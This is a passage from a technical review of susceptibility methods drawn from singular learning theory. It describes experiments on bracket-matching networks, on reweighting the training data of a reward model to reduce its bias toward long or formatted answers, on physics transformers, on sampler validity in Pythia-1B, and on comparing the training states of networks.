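| ((() | reject | reject | yes |
| ))(( | reject | accept | no |

The training data contained no strings on which the rules disagree. Accuracy on those strings shows which rule a network has learned. It is near 1 if the network learned Nested and near 0 if it learned Equal-Count.

When two rules have equal loss, the posterior favours the one with the lower local learning coefficient. Wang and Murfet therefore measured how giving more weight to each training string would change each rule's coefficient. Suppose that each unit of weight added to string X raises the coefficient by 2 for Nested and 1 for Equal-Count, while each unit added to string Y raises it by 1 for Nested and 2 for Equal-Count. Moving one unit of weight from X to Y then changes the Nested coefficient by 1 − 2 = −1 and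 the Equal-Count coefficient by 2 − 1 = 1, which should favour Nested.

The researchers used measurements on 30 networks to pick out two kinds of string. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in "(())))". "Almost equal" strings have two more brackets of one kind than the other, and their running total is mostly below zero, as in "))())(". The researchers generated more strings of each kind, added them to the training data, and trained 100 networks on each version.

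On the original data, average accuracy on the excluded strings was 0.310. With extra "almost nested" strings it fell to 0.004, and all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. With extra "almost equal" strings it rose to 0.497. Both shifts were in the predicted direction, although neither modified dataset included any string on which the rules disagree.

The evidence supported the explanation less well than the prediction. The "almost nested" strings raised the coefficient of Nested and barely affected Equal-Count, as intended. The "almost equal" strings should have raised the coefficient of Equal-Count, but they lowered both, and Nested's by much more. This may be because the first bracket in a string like "))())(" already breaks the Nested rule, while a network that counts has to detect a difference of two at the end. Such strings are easy for Nested, so they could favour it without making Equal-Count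 more complex.

### Reweighting data for a larger model

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied the method to a reward model with about 9 billion weights. A reward model scores answers so that developers can train a chatbot to give better ones. Many reward models favour long or heavily formatted answers. The benchmark has Easy questions, where the better answer is the longer or more formatted one, Normal questions, where both answers have the same style, and Hard questions, where the worse answer is the longer or more formatted one.

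The researchers asked for a higher loss on Easy questions and a lower loss on Hard ones, calculated a weight for each training example, and retrained the model. Average accuracy over five runs was:

| | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% |
| Reweighted data | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% |

The gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17, so the model relied less on style, but it did not become more accurate overall. The weights also helped explain a side effect, a drop in accuracy on safety questions that a model should answer. The researchers traced most of the drop to a small class of training examples and confirmed this by removing them.

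This is good evidence that susceptibilities can guide training at a useful scale, but weaker evidence about internal structure. The observables were losses on a benchmark, not properties of particular parts of the network. The same weights also reduced the bias in models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, and partly in a model with a different architecture, so these weights may describe the training data more than the inside of any one model.

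### The choice of parts and disturbances

Researchers have to choose which parts of the network to measure and which changes in the data to try. If they measure attention heads, a mechanism that occupies half a head or spreads over several doesn't get its own column in the matrix. The size of a response also depends on how different the added text is, so researchers can't directly compare responses to different kinds of text.

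*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) shows how much these choices matter. One transformer in the study predicted the motion of colliding particles, and the disturbance gave more weight to situations with strong collision forces. When only the attention heads' weights varied, the susceptibility changed from positive to negative just as the network's errors on colliding particles fell sharply. It stayed flat throughout training when all the weights varied, so a researcher who measured only the whole network would have missed the change.

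In the other experiment, a transformer learned to fill in a 16-by-16 grid so that filled squares form a connected path from bottom to top. The training grids varied in how densely they were filled. The susceptibility of the whole loss showed little except that the network fitted grids of average density best. Hitchcock and colleagues then counted only the loss on critical squares, which have to be filled for a path to exist. The susceptibility of this loss suggested that sparser grids are better for learning to form paths. When they retrained the network on different mixtures of grids, it did learn faster from sparser ones. The loss and the size of its gradient did not predict this as clearly.

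These results support the method when researchers know what ability they are looking for, but give less support for using it to search an unfamiliar network, where nobody knows in advance which parts or squares matter.

### Small changes and the dominant component

The covariance formula holds only for small changes in the data. In the example with two settings, it predicts an average of 1.70 at h = 0.1, close to the true value of 1.71. At h = 1 it predicts −1, which is impossible because φ is never below 1. Wang and Murfet suggest that changes of this size may explain why their "almost equal" strings had an unexpected effect.

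The problem is worse for weak components, which need larger changes in the data to produce the same response. In the 3-million-weight transformer, the second component is about 7 times weaker than the first in one layer and 16 times weaker in the other, so it needs changes about 7 and 16 times as large.

Baker and colleagues interpret the dominant first component as word segmentation, while Gordon and colleagues remove it before looking for clusters. Part of it may come from how the responses are calculated. Each head's response to a token combines two sets of samples, one in which only that head's weights vary and one in which all the weights vary. The second set contributes the same number to every head's response to that token, apart from a constant factor for each head. This alone would produce a component that is nearly uniform across heads. It doesn't undermine the division that revealed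 the induction circuit, but it makes a component's share of the variation a poor guide to its importance.

### How far the samples move

All of these estimates assume that the sampler stays close enough to the trained network to describe it. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested this assumption in Pythia-1B. With standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. With a pull toward the trained weights strong enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected only the pull, not the loss.

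A strong pull also brings back the problem of rescaling. The one-neuron networks (2, 3) and (6, 1) compute the same function. If we make small random changes of equal size to both weights in each network, the variance of their product is proportional to 2² + 3² = 13 in the first and 6² + 1² = 37 in the second. When the pull outweighs the loss, two sets of weights that compute the same function can therefore give very different responses.

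Ji and colleagues instead scaled the changes to the typical size of the weights and kept only those that preserved the predictions. They compared the resulting geometry with a bracket-matching circuit they had identified separately by intervening on the model. Across 154 points in training, a component's curvature tended to change along with its effect on the output, with a median rank correlation of 0.51. Much of this correlation reflected a trend shared by the whole model. A measure more specific to each component tracked changes in effect across components in general, but not the further growth of circuit components that had already formed. The geometry did track how pairs of components interact when researchers remove both.

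This study did not measure susceptibilities, so it does not refute the results above. Hitchcock and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically test how their results depend on the sampler's settings, and they point to the successful predictions as support. That is a reasonable defence of those results, but each new application needs a similar check.

### Comparing the responses of different networks

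Even if structure causes a pattern of responses, two networks with similar responses may have different structures. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) examines a related question. Truong trained small transformers to add modulo 97, saved them at many points during training, and briefly tripled the penalty on large weights. Truong measured the response as the change in loss on held-out examples 500 steps later.

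This response was a stable property of a saved network. With differences between whole training runs removed, 93% of the variance came from differences between saved networks and 7% from chance in the continued training. By 2,000 steps, the share from differences between saved networks had fallen to 53%.

Truong then described each saved network by 15 measurements of its weights, activations and gradients. Within a training run, these measurements helped predict the response even after accounting for weight size and loss, but the distances between them did not show which networks from different runs would respond alike. Adding the measurements seemed to improve the matching of such networks by 16.1%. However, when Truong shuffled the part of the measurements that weight size and loss could not predict, 30% of the shuffled versions did at least as well.

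The experiment shows that predicting responses within one run is not enough to justify comparing networks across runs. It doesn't show that comparisons based on susceptibilities fail, because it covered one small task, disturbed the training procedure rather than the data, and used 15 measurements that were not susceptibilities. There is some direct evidence that the induction circuit can be compared across runs, since the same division of heads appeared in four separately trained networks. There is less for the 510 clusters, because the larger models used to check them belong to the same family and learned from the same collection of text.
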